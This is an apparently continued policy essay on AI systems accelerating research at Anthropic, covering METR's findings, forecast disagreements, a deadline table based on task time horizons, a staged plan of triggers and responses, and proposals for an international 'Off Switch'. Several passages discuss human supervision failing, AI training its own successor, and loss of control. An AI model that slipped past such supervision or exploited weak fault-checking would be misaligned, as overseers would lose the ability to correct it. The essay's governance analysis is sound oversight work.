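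There are several reasons for caution. Benchmarks may overstate improvement on the rest of the job because their tasks have answers that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look fast by comparison. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence. The team found no serious shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop further progress within a year, but had changed their minds about this several times.

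Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. His concern is reasonable, but governments are learning about the most important signal in this area from a conclusion whose basis they can't examine.

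They would also have missed it if they had watched only released products. The company's estimate from its published models and earlier data was 1.7, and rose to 1.9 only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Forecasters were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed researcher, had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

The warning also came late. METR had complained in May that Anthropic's safety argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR (2026) thought the staff survey behind that argument was weak evidence of the level of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published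 that judgement 113 days after 15 July. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in that time.

### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they predict different events. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, originally gave 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding. By January 2026 it had moved that estimate to the early 2030s and expected superintelligence in 2034. That revision predates the evidence from Anthropic, which thezvi considers several months ahead of the original scenario.

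The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asked about AGI, a much broader capability. It defines AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts' median year for AGI was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. An AI system could develop its successor long before it could outperform good barristers and therapists, so someone might reasonably accept both forecasts.

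The wording of a question can affect forecasts even more. In the survey where AI researchers forecast that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, they forecast the full automation of labour by 2116. Different ways of asking about the same event changed the answers by 10 to 15 years.

A planner concerned with successors should use forecasts of automated AI research and largely ignore those about whole economies. This narrows the range but leaves deep uncertainty, because the forecasts of Clark, who works at a leading company, and Kokotajlo, who has studied the question for years, still differed by some years.

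### Working back from a month-long task

Another way to calculate a deadline is to use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as the upper end of what METR could measure.

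Take as the milestone a task that would fill a working month, about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 16) = 3.4

The table uses three estimates of the doubling time. METR's January estimates were 89 days for the period since 2024 and about seven months for the trend since 2019, while several later estimates were about four months. The table also uses an assumed 18 months for setting up an international system to verify limits on AI research.

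| Doubling time | Month-long task | Latest decision, with 18 months' lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | March 2027 | September 2025 |
| 4 months | June 2027 | December 2025 |
| 7 months | April 2028 | October 2026 |

All three decision dates had passed by December 2026. A government starting then would have about 3, 7 or 17 months before the milestone, so a measure that takes a year would be ready in time only on the slowest trend. The 18 months assumed for verification is a guess. If verification took three years, as treaties easily can, even the latest decision date would move back to April 2025.

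The answer depends heavily on the success rate required. A model that completes half of all month-long tasks might be useful to a company that can check the results, but it would be a poor basis for unsupervised research. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and only 27 minutes at 80%. That gap is 3.4 doublings, as large as the gap between 16 hours and a month.

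If the same ratio holds for newer models, they would reach an 80% success rate on month-long tasks around the start of 2028, in August 2028 or in April 2030. The decision dates would then be July 2026, February 2027 and October 2028, two of which are still ahead. The choice of definition affects these dates as much as the choice of trend.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its tests could not show that a model had reached the milestone until someone wrote and checked much longer tasks. The starting figure is also a minimum, so the true dates could be earlier than those in the table.

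A model's first completion of a month-long task would be a warning that AI may soon be able to run research projects by itself, but it would not be an irreversible event. Anthropic's experience suggests the warning may come late, since the company's research had already doubled in speed before anyone had measured a time horizon near a month.

### A pathway for handing over research

The same uncertainty is easier to handle if planners prepare several responses and tie each to something they can observe, as the Environment Agency does on the Thames. A pathway for automated AI research might look like this:

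| Stage | Observation | Prepared response | Who must act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | None needed | Comparable figures on automation; outside access to unreleased models; records of where large groups of chips are; legal power to order a delay | Companies, legislators, chipmakers |
| Signal | AI leads half of a company's research, or doubles its pace | Monthly reports to a government body, and tests of human supervision | Companies and public testing institutes |
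| Trigger for one company | AI completes some area of research with nobody involved, or supervisors miss too many faults | A fixed delay before the next training run, and a return to human approval | The company's board, or a regulator if the board refuses |
| Trigger for several countries | Companies in more than one country pass that point, or one refuses to delay | Joint limits on large training runs, with inspection | Governments, beginning with the United States and China |

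Anthropic has probably met the signal already, according to METR's estimate. The first stage should therefore be finished, but governments have mostly not begun it. There are no comparable figures for other companies, and no American official has clear authority to order a delay.

A company could avoid the trigger by keeping a person who approves whatever the AI system proposes. Testers could guard against this by hiding known faults in the work and counting how many the supervisors find. If supervisors caught 90% in March and 60% in June, supervision would be failing even though a person still approved every step. The test would cost little, and the company would have an interest in the result, since a supervisor who misses planted faults probably misses real ones.

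The responses at the bottom of the table take the longest to prepare, although officials would use them last. OpenAI can stop a model in seconds. A legislature may need a year or more to give a regulator the power to order a stop, and two governments that distrust each other need longer to agree on inspections. If governments wait for the company trigger before they start work on the international agreement, it will almost certainly come too late.

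Reports also have to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they want companies to adopt a standard reporting format now so that they could share reports with others if coordination became necessary. Competition discourages such sharing, so a government may have to require it. Congress can already issue subpoenas, which would be faster than a new requirement. In his post on METR's findings, thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence that the company removed.

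All the measures in the first row are easy to drop. If the acceleration fades in 2027, companies can stop reporting and the legal power can lapse. The measures are therefore worth adopting even if there is only a modest chance that the feedback loop is strong.

### Whether to build the ability to stop

Clark describes *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by about 1,337 people who work on AI, including senior employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". People can support building a means of slowing AI development without agreeing on when to use it.

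Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had criticised people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them" in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", called for regulation and promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic. President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would pace themselves safely.

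Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was speeding up throughout this period, which weakens any claim that companies will slow down by themselves. It does not refute his argument, because he asked for a joint slowdown. Anthropic has maintained that one laboratory pausing alone would change only who leads.

One argument for racing is that if American companies stop and Chinese ones don't, the Chinese government might control the first AI system to develop its own successor, and the country that gets there first might keep its advantage permanently. This is a serious objection to an open-ended pause by one country, but a much weaker objection to preparing for a joint pause, since tracking chips and agreeing on inspections need not delay any American training run.

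Faster research also makes pauses harder to agree on. Suppose a company is 17 weeks ahead of its rival, measured at the old pace of research. If it pauses for six weeks while the rival continues at that pace, its lead shrinks to 11 weeks. If the rival is working twice as fast, it makes 12 weeks' worth of progress during the pause, and the lead shrinks to five. A company that would accept a short pause today may consider the same pause reckless in a year, so rivals should agree on the terms before research speeds up further.

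The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, has made the fullest case for preparing to halt frontier AI development. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of monitoring and restricting dangerous AI work. They would later use it to stop development, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that resuming was safe.

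Someone can support building the Off Switch, the ability to halt AI development, without supporting a halt. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt their fears should want humanity to have this ability in case it decides to stop. It would also help against terrorism and other dangers. Their estimate of the risk is far more disputed, but the case for building the switch doesn't depend on it. A 50% chance that we will want to stop within ten years would be ample reason to find out how.

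They compare this plan with three others: a national project in which the United States races for control, continued light regulation, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate the race as highly likely to end in war, loss of control or a harmful lock-in. The stand-off works only while rivals can see and damage each other's projects. This is easier when training takes many thousands of chips than it would be if better methods cut the number needed to ten.

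*AI 2040*, Kokotajlo's follow-up to his scenario, explores a more cooperative route. In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed a plan in which the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other, so that neither races out of fear. This transparency would also give each side earlier notice that the other was handing research over to AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that a decisive moment is near. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change the economy because businesses had to reorganise around it. They expect people to find and correct most problems along the way. They favour making society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures against speculative dangers could concentrate power in a few hands. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International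 AI Safety Report*, made a similar point to the Irish Examiner about the "enormous inertia in the real world".

This argument is persuasive about hospitals, courts and factories, but less so about AI companies, which themselves use the research automation they build. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in six months, and no outside organisation had to change how it worked. Progress inside AI companies could therefore be fast while its effects outside remained slow, at least for a time. But Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about benchmarks also apply to METR's findings, because an AI system that improves twice as fast at well-specified tasks may be making much less progress on the vague, messy tasks that research also involves.

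The warning about concentrated power also applies to the Off Switch. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in under their favoured plan as middling, no lower than under light regulation. Whoever can stop all frontier AI work can also decide who may restart it, and a government might use that control to protect its own position. Requiring several governments to agree on any halt, and to vote every year to continue it, would reduce that danger. It would also make the switch slower to use and easier for one member to block, so the governments designing it would have to decide whether they fear misuse more than a delayed or blocked halt.
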